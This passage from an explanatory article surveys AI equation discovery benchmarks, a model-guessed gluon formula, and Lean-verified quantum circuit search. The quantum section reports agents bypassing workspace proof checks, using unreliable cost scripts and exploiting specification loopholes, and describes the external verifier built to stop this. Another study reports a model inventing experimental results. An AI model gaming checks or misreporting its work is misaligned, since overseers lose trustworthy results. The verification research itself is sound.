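The published experiments didn't use a language model, so whether the descriptions help one is still untested. The experiments used an ordinary evolutionary search to adjust ten numbers in a fixed ranking rule. On 150 held-out cases, the tuned rule averaged 95.8% of the best possible value, compared with 95.2% for a random search with the same budget and 94.0% for a simple rule that serves the most important requests first. Including broken links in the training cases seemed to help when links failed in the test (93.4% against 91.9%), but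 the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The held-out cases all used the same artificial network as the search. The team also ran searches on an official model of a national network and tested the resulting rules on 12 metropolitan networks that weren't used in those searches. On these 12 networks, the rules evolved to favor important requests averaged 61.34%, compared with 61.26% for the simple rule.

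## Formulas inferred from data

A forecasting program can be useful even if nobody knows why it works, but scientists often want a short formula that shows how quantities depend on each other and holds in conditions nobody has measured. They call the search for such a formula symbolic regression. An evaluator can measure how closely a candidate formula fits the data, but a wrong formula can fit very well. A language model can also produce the right formula just because a textbook in its training data contained it.

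### How LLM-SR finds a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and finds the best constants. Symbolic regression also finds the form. Established programs such as PySR do this by evolution, changing and recombining formulas without using information about what the variables mean. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the forms instead.

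The prompt describes the scientific problem and its variables, and includes the scoring code and a few earlier formulas. The model replies with an equation skeleton, a short Python function with placeholders for the constants. For a cooling cup of coffee, the skeleton might be

T = a + b × exp(−ct)

where T is the temperature and t is the time. A standard numerical optimizer then finds the values of a, b and c that give the smallest average squared error on the data, and that error determines the skeleton's score. LLM-SR stores good skeletons and reuses them in later prompts, much as FunSearch does.

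The model can therefore use the fact that cooling often follows an exponential curve without having to produce the constant c = 0.0372. A good form also rarely gets a bad score just because its first constants were wrong.

### A close fit to the wrong formula

Suppose the true relationship is y = sin x, but all the data come from inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. In that range, the formula x − x³/6 matches sin x to within 0.0003, so even slight measurement noise would hide the difference. But at x = 3, the formula gives −1.5, while sin x is about 0.14. Testing the formula on held-out data wouldn't reveal the mistake if those data came from the same range.

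### Recall instead of inference

For years, the standard test for symbolic regression was a set of about a hundred equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. A language model told that the variables are two masses, a distance and a gravitational force can write down Newton's law of gravitation without using the data.

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues found signs that language models had already seen the Feynman equations. LLM-SR reached low errors on them in fewer than 20 rounds, but its error fell more slowly on new problems that the team had designed to be unfamiliar. The text of the Feynman problems was also more predictable to a second model.

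A language model can recall a correct law instead of inferring it from the data, and a fit score doesn't show which it did. But recalling a known law is weak evidence that the model could find an unknown one. A model may also return the textbook equation even when the data depart from it.

### LLM-SRBench

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench*, a benchmark of 239 problems in two groups, to make it harder for models to rely on recalling known formulas. For the 111 problems in the LSR-Transform group, they solved Feynman equations for a different variable. For example, the kinetic energy formula E = ½mv² would become v = √(2E/m). They dropped any problem that a model could solve without data.

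The 128 problems in LSR-Synth cover chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, and their formulas combine familiar terms with invented ones. The formula for a reaction rate might include the usual −kA², where A is a concentration, and an unusual term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). Two experts checked that the formulas were plausible.

The benchmark has separate scores for fit and form. A formula is numerically accurate if its error is at most 10% at every test point. It is symbolically accurate if it has the same form as the true equation, even if its constants differ. The table shows the results for LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

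| Problems | Symbolically accurate | Numerically accurate |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSR-Transform | 31.5% | 39.6% |
| LSR-Synth: chemistry | 11.1% | 52.8% |
| LSR-Synth: biology | 16.7% | 29.2% |
| LSR-Synth: physics | 9.9% | 36.4% |
| LSR-Synth: materials science | 20.2% | 88.3% |

In materials science, most of the formulas fit well but had the wrong form, much as x − x³/6 fits sin x near zero. The highest symbolic accuracy of any system in the study was 31.5%, on LSR-Transform. The paper gives 28.1% as the best result on LSR-Synth, but that figure covers only materials science. The best system's average across all four subjects was about 13.5%.

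### The best scores of 2026

Later systems fit the LSR-Synth data much better. The table gives the share of problems on which a formula's predictions were within 1% of the true values. For comparison, it includes SR-Scientist, an earlier system in which a language model writes its own analysis code.

| Method | Language model used during the test | Within 1% | Symbolically accurate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
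| SR-Scientist | Yes | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed library of terms | No | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Evolved tools | No | 77.5% | Not reported |
| Evolved tools and a trained model | Yes | 79.1% | Not reported |

The last two rows come from *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.5 write and improve a set of numerical tools, such as routines that fit particular families of equations, and then trained a smaller model to use them. The smaller model solved nothing without the tools, but the tools did almost as well as the full system when run in a fixed order with no model.

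These two scores are stricter because they include every test point, while the first two rows ignore up to about 5% of them. Under the looser rule, the full system's score rises to 96.1%. But GPT-5.5 developed the tools on problems from the same benchmark, so this is not a held-out result. On a separate set of 240 problems based on Feynman's equations, the full system solved 63.8%, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method. Here too, the tools alone came close, at 62.1%, so the trained model's memory of textbooks can explain little of the full system's score.

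The fixed library comes from *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026). It contains simple terms such as x², x³, sin x, exp(x) and products of variables, with at most 60 candidates per problem. An ordinary program adds whichever term reduces the error most, refits all the constants, and repeats this up to five times. It has no access to the names of the variables or the subject of the problem.

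When Yao and colleagues added terms proposed by a language model, the program solved hardly any more problems. The terms helped substantially only after the team reduced the library to polynomials. The equations in LSR-Synth may be new as a whole, but most consist of familiar parts, so a high score doesn't show that a system used scientific knowledge. Even with the fixed library, which gave higher symbolic accuracy than any earlier published system, the program found the right form for only about one problem in five.

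A language model may be more useful for directing a conventional search for equations than for writing them itself. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) compares the two approaches on Feynman's equations. When a model chose the settings for the search program PySR, an average of 95.8% of test predictions were within 10% of the true value. The average was 92.2% for PySR alone and 89.2% for a model that wrote the equations itself. Results varied widely between problems, so these differences are only suggestive.

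### NewtonBench and other altered worlds

A model that remembers E = ½mv² can solve it for v, so LSR-Transform doesn't rule out recall. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *NewtonBench*, and *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) also describes LSR-Transform as possibly more open to memorization than LSR-Synth. Zheng and colleagues instead changed the laws of physics in simulated worlds. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so a model that recalled Newton's law would be wrong.

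NewtonBench has 108 altered laws from 12 areas of physics. Each appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. The agent has to choose its own experiments instead of getting a table of data. In the simplest setting it measures the force directly, while in a harder one it may see only how objects move. GPT-5 found the right form of the law in 75.9% of all tasks, but in only 40.3% of those that put the most heavily altered laws in the most complex systems.

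*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 72.1%, the best 2026 result among these studies. This is lower than GPT-5's score, but the team used Muse-Glimmer-30B and two of Google's lighter Flash models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Their system records every hypothesis and which observations support or contradict it. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 46.6% to 60.9%.

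Yu and colleagues also found that, without the record, that model made claims its own data did not support in 25.1% of 243 attempts, for example by misreading or inventing experimental results. In 15.7%, it identified evidence that conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. With the record, these rates fell to 19.8% and 9.5%.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, also shows that fitting the data well does not guarantee discovering the law behind it. GPT-5.5 had a lower prediction error than Claude Opus 4.7 (0.002 against 0.01) but passed the benchmark's test for discovering the law less often (21.7% of attempts against 26.4%).

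Even the measure of fit can be faulty. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) audited 576 NewtonBench submissions. The benchmark's error score ignores plus and minus signs, so a formula that gives −5 where the answer is 5 gets a perfect score at that point. Two submissions had wrong signs and very low errors. The score also leaves out points where a formula gives no valid number. One formula gave predictions for only 770 of 4,259 points, yet its error was below its group's average.

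### What each check can refute

Several other checks can expose a wrong formula that fits the data. The review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends building some of them into future systems, including constraints from units and symmetry.

Both sides of an equation must have the same units. The time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A candidate with √(g/L) must be wrong, because its result is in "per second" instead of seconds. Checking units can't detect a wrong pure number, such as 3π in place of 2π. It is also weak when a formula has fitted constants, because their units can make almost any formula balance. Zheng and colleagues kept their altered laws consistent this way. For example, if gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, they can give the gravitational constant an extra factor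 of meters.

**Limiting cases.** Scientists often know how a quantity behaves at an extreme, even if they don't have the full formula. For small angles, sin x is close to x, and x − x³/6 passes that test. But if the quantity must stay between −1 and 1, scientists can reject the formula without new data, because it falls without limit as x grows.

If x − x³/6 is proposed as a formula for sin x, it passes one symmetry test, because both expressions change sign when x does. But the sine also repeats every 2π, so it is zero at 2π, where x − x³/6 is about −35. A symmetry or limiting case can refute a formula only if it holds in the system under study. If that system's laws have been altered, testing against a textbook symmetry or limit could rule out the right formula.

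**Data outside the fitted range** can refute a formula that works only where the search had data. All the methods tested on LLM-SRBench had larger errors outside the original range, and those with higher symbolic accuracy tended to do better there. Li and colleagues' system, however, scored higher outside the range than inside it (85.3% against 79.1%), probably because fewer of the true values there were close to zero, where a tiny absolute error can be a huge percentage error.

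**Algebraic equivalence.** Two formulas can look different but give the same value for every input, like sin 2x and 2 sin x cos x. A proposed formula that is equivalent to a known law isn't new. One input where their values differ is enough to disprove equivalence. On a benchmark, the same comparison with the hidden law shows whether the proposed formula is right, but real research has no hidden law to check against.

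Many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether two formulas are equivalent, and the judge can make mistakes. On LLM-SRBench, GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 problems. Yao and colleagues ran their judge ten times and counted a formula as correct only if all ten answers were yes. *SymbolicArena* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5 to judge equivalence but calculates scores with ordinary code. These judges usually ignore the values of constants, so a formula can count as symbolically accurate and still make poor predictions.

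**New experiments.** Experiments are most informative where rival formulas predict different results. For sin x and x − x³/6, a measurement at x = 3 is far more useful than one at x = 0.5. Mandve and Fernando tested a planner that looks for such points. When the models could run code, choosing points where the formulas disagreed gave lower average errors on the medium-difficulty tasks than choosing points at random, but it didn't recover the right law more reliably. With GPT-4.1, the two disagreement methods each recovered 10 laws in 24 attempts, and random choice recovered 11.

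A new experiment can refute any formula that predicts its result wrongly, but it can't prove one.

### From guess to proof: the gluon formula

In theoretical physics, a formula can sometimes be proved by deriving it exactly from an accepted theory. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) did this in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* for a formula that GPT-5.2 Pro had guessed from a pattern. The team included physicists from the Institute for Advanced Study, Vanderbilt, Cambridge, Harvard and OpenAI.

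Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a particular collision from a number called its scattering amplitude. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on whether it spins with or against its direction of motion. Physicists often assumed that if exactly one gluon has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero at "tree level", the simplest level of approximation.

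The usual argument for this fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, called half-collinear, because it depends on a mathematical choice that isn't allowed in that case. This alignment is possible with complex momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions, but not in ordinary spacetime, so a particle collider can't test the result directly.

The team could still calculate the amplitude with a version of the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams. The general expression has one term for three gluons, two for four, eight for five and 32 for six. In one region, where a single gluon decays into all the others, these expressions shrink to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro extended the pattern to any number of gluons, n:

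amplitude = the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of ½ [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2 + … + m)]

Here s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons or groups of gluons in its brackets, and 2 + … + m means the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. For four gluons, the formula is

½ [s(2, 3) + s(1, 2)] × ½ [s(3, 4) + s(1, 2 + 3)]

If the first two signs are both −1 and the last two are both +1, the amplitude is −1 × 1 = −1. If the two signs in either bracket differ, the amplitude is 0. These amplitudes leave out a standard factor that depends on the momenta, so the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

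A pattern in the cases from three to six gluons doesn't establish the case of seven, just as forty primes don't show that n² + n + 41 always gives a prime. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula for every n. The proof has three steps:

1. The recursion contains products of switches, each equal to 0 or 1. In the decay region, an argument about weighted averages shows that certain products always include a switch equal to 0, so they vanish.
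2. This removes every term of the recursion except one.
3. The remaining term contains switches that are 1 only when two signs, s and t, agree. Such a switch equals ½(1 + st). The term multiplies it by s, which gives ½(s + t) because s² = 1. These are the factors in GPT-5.2 Pro's formula.

Guevara and colleagues checked the solution by hand with the Berends–Giele recursion. They also tested it against identities that gluon amplitudes must satisfy:

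- **Weinberg's soft theorem** is a limiting case. As the energy of one gluon falls to zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude for the remaining gluons times a known factor. For the last gluon, that factor is exactly the last factor in the formula.
- **U(1) decoupling** requires certain amplitudes to add up to zero when one gluon moves through every position in the order.
- **The Kleiss–Kuijf relations** are further equations connecting the amplitudes for different orders.
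- **Reflection** requires the amplitude to stay the same when the order is reversed if n is even, and to change sign if n is odd.
- **Cyclicity** requires the amplitude to stay the same when the gluons rotate through the order. This is a weaker test of the new formula, because the decay region singles out gluon 1 and the team used cyclicity to extend the formula to the other gluons.

These identities can refute a formula, but most of them would not have refuted the old assumption. If every amplitude with four or more gluons were zero, all the identities except the soft theorem would still hold, because they only relate or sum amplitudes with the same number of gluons. The soft theorem would fail because it relates the four-gluon amplitude to the three-gluon one, which is not zero in the half-collinear case.

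The short formula applies only to the decay region. Guevara and colleagues say that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory is still unclear. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) uses the same loophole to extend the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The older result still holds for ordinary momenta. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) rederives that the amplitudes for more than three particles generally vanish, and cites the half-collinear case as the exception.

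## Quantum programs proved correct during the search

One model guessed the gluon formula, and another proved it afterwards. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, published in November 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI required proofs during the search itself. They had language-model agents look for quantum programs that need fewer resources, and accepted a candidate only after Lean had checked a proof that it was correct. Most of these programs are too large for anyone to test.

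### Why nobody can test a large quantum program

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. A quantum program applies a series of operations called gates to qubits, and the series is called a circuit. To describe the state of n qubits, an ordinary computer generally has to store one number for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of bits. For 40 qubits that is about 1.1 trillion numbers, or 17.6 terabytes at 16 bytes each, and every extra qubit doubles the total.

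According to *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026), a study of circuit benchmarks, an ordinary computer can check a general circuit only up to roughly 40 qubits. The smallest of the three scientific simulations that Shirobokov and colleagues worked on needs 333 qubits.

The programs can't be run yet either. According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), today's quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many useful algorithms. The qubits are also error-prone, so a large machine will have to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. Shirobokov and colleagues expect the first error-corrected machines to run about a million operations, while many of the most promising applications need between a billion and a quadrillion.

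Quantum programs would be hard to debug even on a large, reliable quantum computer. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *QEDIA* that measuring a quantum system generally changes its state, so a programmer can't simply look at the intermediate values. Quantum mechanics also rules out copying an unknown state, so the programmer can't save a copy to study later.

### Hoare triples

A proof can show that a program works without running it. One standard way to state what the proof must show is a Hoare triple, which consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. In the version that Shirobokov and colleagues use, it means that if the precondition holds at the start, the program will finish and the postcondition will hold at the end. Take this two-line program:

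1. x := x + 1
2. y := 2x

Suppose the precondition is x ≥ 0 and the postcondition is y ≥ 2. The proof works backwards from the postcondition. For y to be at least 2 after line 2, x must be at least 1 before it. For x to be at least 1 after line 1, x must be at least 0 before it. This is the precondition, so the triple holds for every non-negative x.

Quantum programs need a more flexible version of the triple, because a quantum state can partially satisfy a condition. Each condition therefore has a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that a measurement would find it satisfied. The triple means that the postcondition's value at the end is at least the precondition's value at the start.

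For example, Ren and colleagues verified a program that tries an operation up to N times, with a 3/4 chance of success each time. Their triple guarantees that the program succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4⁻ᴺ, which is about 98.4% for three attempts.

### A specification with blanks

The researchers specify each task in a Lean file that states exactly what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses. The word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing definition or proof, marks each part the agents must fill in. These parts are the circuit, the number of extra working qubits, the claimed resource count, and proofs that the circuit and the count are correct.

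One task, from nuclear fusion research, requires a circuit that simulates a fast alpha particle moving among 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons. The simulation helps physicists calculate how quickly the fuel absorbs the particle's energy. The specification allows an error of at most 0.01 for every physically possible state of the electrons and every arrangement of the protons. The circuit must also return its working qubits to zero, since leftover information could interfere with later steps.

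For this task and most of the others, a circuit's score is its number of qubits multiplied by its number of T gates, and lower is better. T gates take a lot of resources to run on an error-corrected machine, and the specification doesn't count most other basic gates. A circuit with 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates scores 369,800. If later gates depend on a measurement, the count uses the outcome with the highest score.

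Teams of agents based on Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, then search for circuits and proofs, using Lean's error messages as feedback. They publish verified circuits on a shared wiki and discuss unproved ideas in an online forum every four hours. By default, a new circuit replaces the one on the wiki only if it passes the full check and uses at least 5% fewer resources. In the three scientific simulations, ideas from other teams accounted for an average of 39% of the reduction in resource use made once both the wiki and the forum were in use. Teams can build on each other's circuits without reviewing the code, because a circuit with an invalid proof never reaches the wiki.

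### How the external check works

Agents can edit any file in their own workspace, so a successful check there proves little. An agent could weaken the theorem, for example, or change the definition of cost. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore check every submission outside the workspace with the Lean Comparator, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources. The check has six steps:

1. The researchers freeze the specification at a particular version, so the agents can't change what counts as a solution.
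2. The verifier replays the submission in a clean sandbox. If an agent has turned off a check in its workspace, this has no effect here.
3. The verifier confirms that the theorems are unchanged, along with every definition they depend on. A theorem that the cost is below 1,000 would be worthless if an agent had redefined every cost as zero.
4. The verifier looks up which axioms the proof relies on. It allows only three standard ones, which are general rules of logic and mathematics, so an agent can't simply assume that its circuit works.
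5. The verifier rejects the proof if any "sorry" remains.
6. The verifier checks that the proved cost matches the cost the agent claimed.

If Lean and the verifier work correctly, a circuit that passes has the properties stated in the specification, however long the search runs. The researchers can read the specification once instead of reviewing thousands of lines of proof for each candidate.

### The results and their baselines

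The table shows the results for four of the five tasks. Many quantum algorithms calculate arcsin, the inverse of the sine function, as an intermediate step. The photochemistry task simulates a molecule of 47 atoms for one femtosecond, and the last task estimates energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down medicines.

| Task | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
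| Arcsin | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290 times |
| Fusion | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Photochemistry | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Cytochrome P450 | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

A proof guarantees the new circuit's resource use, but the size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. The largest reduction has the weakest baseline, a circuit published in 2018. Shirobokov and colleagues added up the T gates in its two main parts, multiplied by the 245 qubits that the larger part needs, and ignored the rest of the circuit. This underestimates the old circuit's resource use, and that circuit is also several times less accurate than the new one. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a more recent circuit for square roots could cut the baseline to as little as a third, which would lower the reduction to about 97 times.

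The other baselines are more demanding. For fusion, Shirobokov and colleagues put the figures from a 2024 paper into that paper's own formula. For photochemistry, the published figure was 6.77 × 10¹⁵, but two of the same authors had since found a tighter bound on the number of steps, so Shirobokov and colleagues applied that bound to the old circuit before comparing. For cytochrome P450, they roughly halved the published figure by adding improvements from later papers. Against the original published figures, the reductions would have been about 11.2 times for photochemistry and 5.2 times for P450, instead of 8.2 and 2.5.

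The fifth task is parallel search, in which a quantum program looks for marked items in a long list and can make several queries at once. The goal is to minimize the expected number of rounds of queries. The team compared its programs with the best published method for each of 121 combinations of queries per round and number of marked items. The new programs reduce the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57 when finding all the marked items, and up to 1.22 when finding any one of them. They match the best earlier methods when there is only one marked item.

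The 2.57 figure is the largest gain among the 121 combinations and is not typical. Most of the baselines each come from a single paper, so some of the gain comes from combining published ideas. One older paper gave only a rough estimate for its final clean-up stage, so the team had to work out a concrete version before making a comparison.

All three scientific simulations use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines, so they would be improvements whichever resource mattered more. They are still far too large for early hardware. The fusion circuit needs 4,338 logical qubits and about 106 billion T gates per run.

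Lean can't check whether any of this is new. The main saving for cytochrome P450 comes from giving each term of the calculation its own qubit instead of storing the term's number in binary. Earlier researchers had found this slightly worse than the usual method and suggested mixing the two, as the agents did. Part of the photochemistry circuit also follows published proposals. But Shirobokov and colleagues describe several of the mechanisms in parallel search as new, including the one behind the largest gains.

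### A shortcut that needs a proof

The fusion circuit shows how a proof can justify an unusual shortcut. A quantum simulation consists of many repeated steps, whose number grows with the total strength of the interactions. The older method had to allow for every state the qubits can represent, including physically impossible ones.

The agents' circuit uses the Pauli exclusion principle, which here means that at most two electrons can occupy the same point on a grid. If n electrons are at a point, part of the interaction should be proportional to 1 − n. The circuit calculates cos(πn/2) instead:

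| Electrons at the point (n) | 1 − n | cos(πn/2) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 |

The two expressions agree for zero, one and two electrons but not for three. The agents proved in Lean that three electrons never occupy the same point in any state the specification covers. The cosine stays between −1 and 1, so impossible states with many electrons at one point no longer increase the number of steps. The final circuit needs 12.8 times fewer steps than the baseline, although each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates.

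The specification determines whether such a shortcut is allowed. In the photochemistry task, the circuit must be accurate even for impossible states, such as three electrons at one point, because the team wanted to match the earlier work.

### What the verifier caught and what it missed

Shirobokov and colleagues found that some candidates had broken proofs or inaccurate costs. For example, some bypassed the Lean checks in the agents' workspace, and some cost estimates came from unreliable scripts instead of proofs. The external verifier and criticism from other teams filtered out these candidates.

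The other candidates exploited loopholes in the specification. Some took advantage of how it counted Toffoli gates, without improving the circuit. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and these studies usually count it as four T gates. If a specification counted T gates but left out Toffoli gates, an agent could lower the official count by using more Toffoli gates, even if the circuit then took more resources to run.

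The verifier can't reject such a candidate, because the theorem is true and the proof is valid. As with the flaws in AlphaEvolve's scoring code, someone has to notice the problem and change the rules. The researchers and agent teams closed the loopholes by revising the specification. The final specifications for the three simulations require the agents to break every Toffoli gate down into basic gates, and the correctness proof covers the circuit at that level.

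The cytochrome P450 task could have had an even simpler loophole. Chemists mainly want the molecule's lowest energy, so a natural specification would ask for a circuit that estimates this one number. A circuit with no gates could meet that specification by always returning a constant close to the right answer, much as GenProg's program passed its sorting tests by returning an empty list.

Shirobokov and colleagues therefore required the same circuit to estimate every energy up to 0.1 hartree (a unit of energy used in chemistry) above the lowest, with a typical error of at most 0.001 hartree. A constant estimate can be within 0.001 hartree of two energies only if they are at most 0.002 hartree apart, so it can't be that accurate across a range 50 times as wide.

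### Why the specification now carries the risk

When researchers require a proof, a mistake in the specification can affect every accepted candidate at once, whereas candidates that are only tested can each fail in their own way. Longer searches don't help, because they give the agents more chances to find programs that exploit the mistake.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Lean-QuantumAlg*. Swapping two qubits takes three CNOT gates. An agent could prove that a circuit swaps the qubits, and then "prove" its gate count by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Both proofs are valid, but the second doesn't refer to the circuit. In larger programs, an agent could also declare a subroutine of many gates to be a single gate, or count only one run of a program that has to be repeated until it succeeds.

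Zhang and colleagues built a Lean framework that prevents this by calculating a program's resource use from the same execution that the agent proves correct. People still have to review the statement of the problem and the list of allowed operations. For a quantum attack on RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, they must review roughly 830 of about 193,000 lines of code (0.43%) if someone has already audited the framework itself, or about 4,400 lines (2.29%) if not. These line counts don't measure how hard the code is to understand, and a single wrong definition could make the theorem misleading.

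A specification can also be free of loopholes and still leave out part of the practical problem:

- The cytochrome P450 circuit starts from a state with a definite energy, and the cost of preparing that state isn't included. In practice, the starting state is only approximate. If it has a 25% chance of giving the lowest energy, finding that energy takes four runs on average.
- The same task uses a simplified model of the enzyme with 58 orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy. Ordinary computers can now calculate the energies of this model accurately. They still can't settle the order of the real enzyme's closest energy levels, because that also depends on orbitals the model omits.
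- The photochemistry circuit needs more than three million rotation angles. The proof shows that suitable angles exist, but nobody has calculated them for a circuit this large.

Earlier resource estimates also have the first and third of these gaps, so the comparisons are still fair. But none of the verified programs is a complete solution that a laboratory could run once a large enough machine exists.

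### Searches that test circuits instead

Some quantum circuits are easy to test. If a circuit starts with a single string of bits and uses only a restricted set of gates called kickmix, its state at every step is a single string of bits with a plus or minus sign. An ordinary computer can then follow 100 qubits by storing 100 bits and a sign, instead of about 10³⁰ numbers.

Testing a circuit on every string of bits is enough in principle, because the results, including the signs, determine what the circuit does to any superposition. The 256 tests of a matrix multiplication scheme work the same way. But the arcsin circuit has 2⁵⁰ possible input strings, about a quadrillion, so a test can cover only a sample.

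Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, used testing to check circuits for eight tasks in chemistry, number theory and other fields. For seven tasks, the circuits need fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published ones. For the eighth, which involves division in modular arithmetic, the search found a new design with a better trade-off between qubit and gate counts. A Chinese-language news report, *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), explains that the evaluator runs each circuit on sampled inputs and checks the output, the sign and whether the working qubits are clean. The model, Claude Mythos 5, receives the errors and the score and revises its design.

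Some of the tasks allow a few failures, and Gu and colleagues point out that a circuit can then save resources by leaving out parts needed only for rare inputs. Random testing suits this kind of requirement. A circuit that fails on 1 input in 10,000 would pass all of 10,000 random tests about 37% of the time, but all of 30,000 only about 5% of the time. Passing all 30,000 is therefore good evidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, but it can't show that there are none.

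*Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026) applies a similar method to circuits for finance and keeps the final tests separate from those used during development. In one case, the development tests exposed a mistake in a program that Claude wrote to choose the circuit's constants. Claude corrected it, and the final circuit had a computational cost 1.31 times lower than the reference. The paper describes this circuit as having passed "empirical screening", which is a weaker claim than that it was proved correct.

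An evaluator can also be exact for a limited class of problems. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026), Crichigno and Flammia validated and froze the evaluator for each challenge before any agent submitted a solution. It then checked every reported result exactly, which removes sampling uncertainty. The checks still depend on the evaluator's code, which Claude wrote, and the competing agents were also based on Claude models. Validating the evaluator in advance is therefore an important safeguard against mistakes that the evaluator and the agents might share. Shirobokov and colleagues note that such methods work only for circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate.

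### Testing first, then proving

For arcsin, Shirobokov and colleagues combined the two approaches. Agents first searched among kickmix circuits, which take seconds to test. The best circuit then went to agents that had to prove each improvement in Lean. At first these agents kept to circuits that could still be translated into kickmix, but later they used gates that the tests can't handle.

| Stage | Qubits | T gates | Cost | Reduction from the baseline |
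|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search with tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217 times |
| Search with proofs, kickmix-compatible circuit | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260 times |
| Search with proofs, wider set of gates | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292 times |

Most of the improvement therefore came from the search with tests, and the search with proofs reduced the cost by about another quarter. The final proof also covers every possible input, which the tests could not do.

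The last stage shows what the wider set of gates made possible. The circuit divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals and approximates arcsin on each with a quadratic. To look up the coefficients for the right interval, it calculates each bit of a coefficient by combining several products of other bits. In the kickmix version, each product takes four T gates, so seven products take 28.

The new version puts the coefficient's qubit into a superposition of 0 and 1. It records the products in the relative phase between the two parts, then recombines the parts to get the right bit. This takes 2r + 2 T gates for r products, so seven products take 16. The kickmix simulator can't simulate this step because the qubit is no longer either 0 or 1.

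Nagda and colleagues also paired a fast check with a slow one, but they used both on the same kind of gadget. Here, the slower check also let the agents consider circuits that they would have had to exclude with the fast check alone.

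## Asymptotic algorithms that no test run can confirm

Each of the verified quantum programs has a definite size and number of gates. Many other results in computer science describe how the resources an algorithm needs grow with the size of its input, and no test run can confirm these claims. In late 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic settled several of the field's oldest questions about growth rates. Trust in these results therefore depends almost entirely on proofs.

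### Why running the code can't settle a growth rate

Suppose one method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.37 operations, and a new one takes about n^2.25. The new method saves a factor of n^0.12, which grows very slowly. Growth rates also leave out constant factors, so the new method might take 100 × n^2.25 operations. The table compares the two methods with and without the factor of 100.

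| n | New method, equal constants | New method, constant 100 times larger |
|---:|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 times faster | 58 times slower |
| 10,000 | 3.0 times faster | 33 times slower |
| 1 million | 5.2 times faster | 19 times slower |
| 1 billion | 12 times faster | 8.3 times slower |
| 10^16.7 | 100 times faster | Equal |

A matrix with 10^16.7 rows and columns has about 10^33 entries, far more than any computer can store. With the larger constant, the new method would be slower in every comparison that anyone could run, but the claim about its growth rate would still be true.

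Tests can also make an algorithm look faster than it is. Suppose a program takes 100n² + n³/1,000,000 steps. Doubling n from 5,000 to 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by 4.0002, and a quadratic program would give almost exactly 4. The cubic term becomes larger than the quadratic term only when n exceeds 100 million.

Test runs are even less able to confirm a lower bound, the claim that no algorithm can do better, because it covers every possible algorithm, including those that nobody has written. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a recent example involving the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. In November 2026 Anthropic released a Lean-verified proof that the amount of computation needed to find the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size, and OpenAI released its own proof a few hours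 later. The result settles a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

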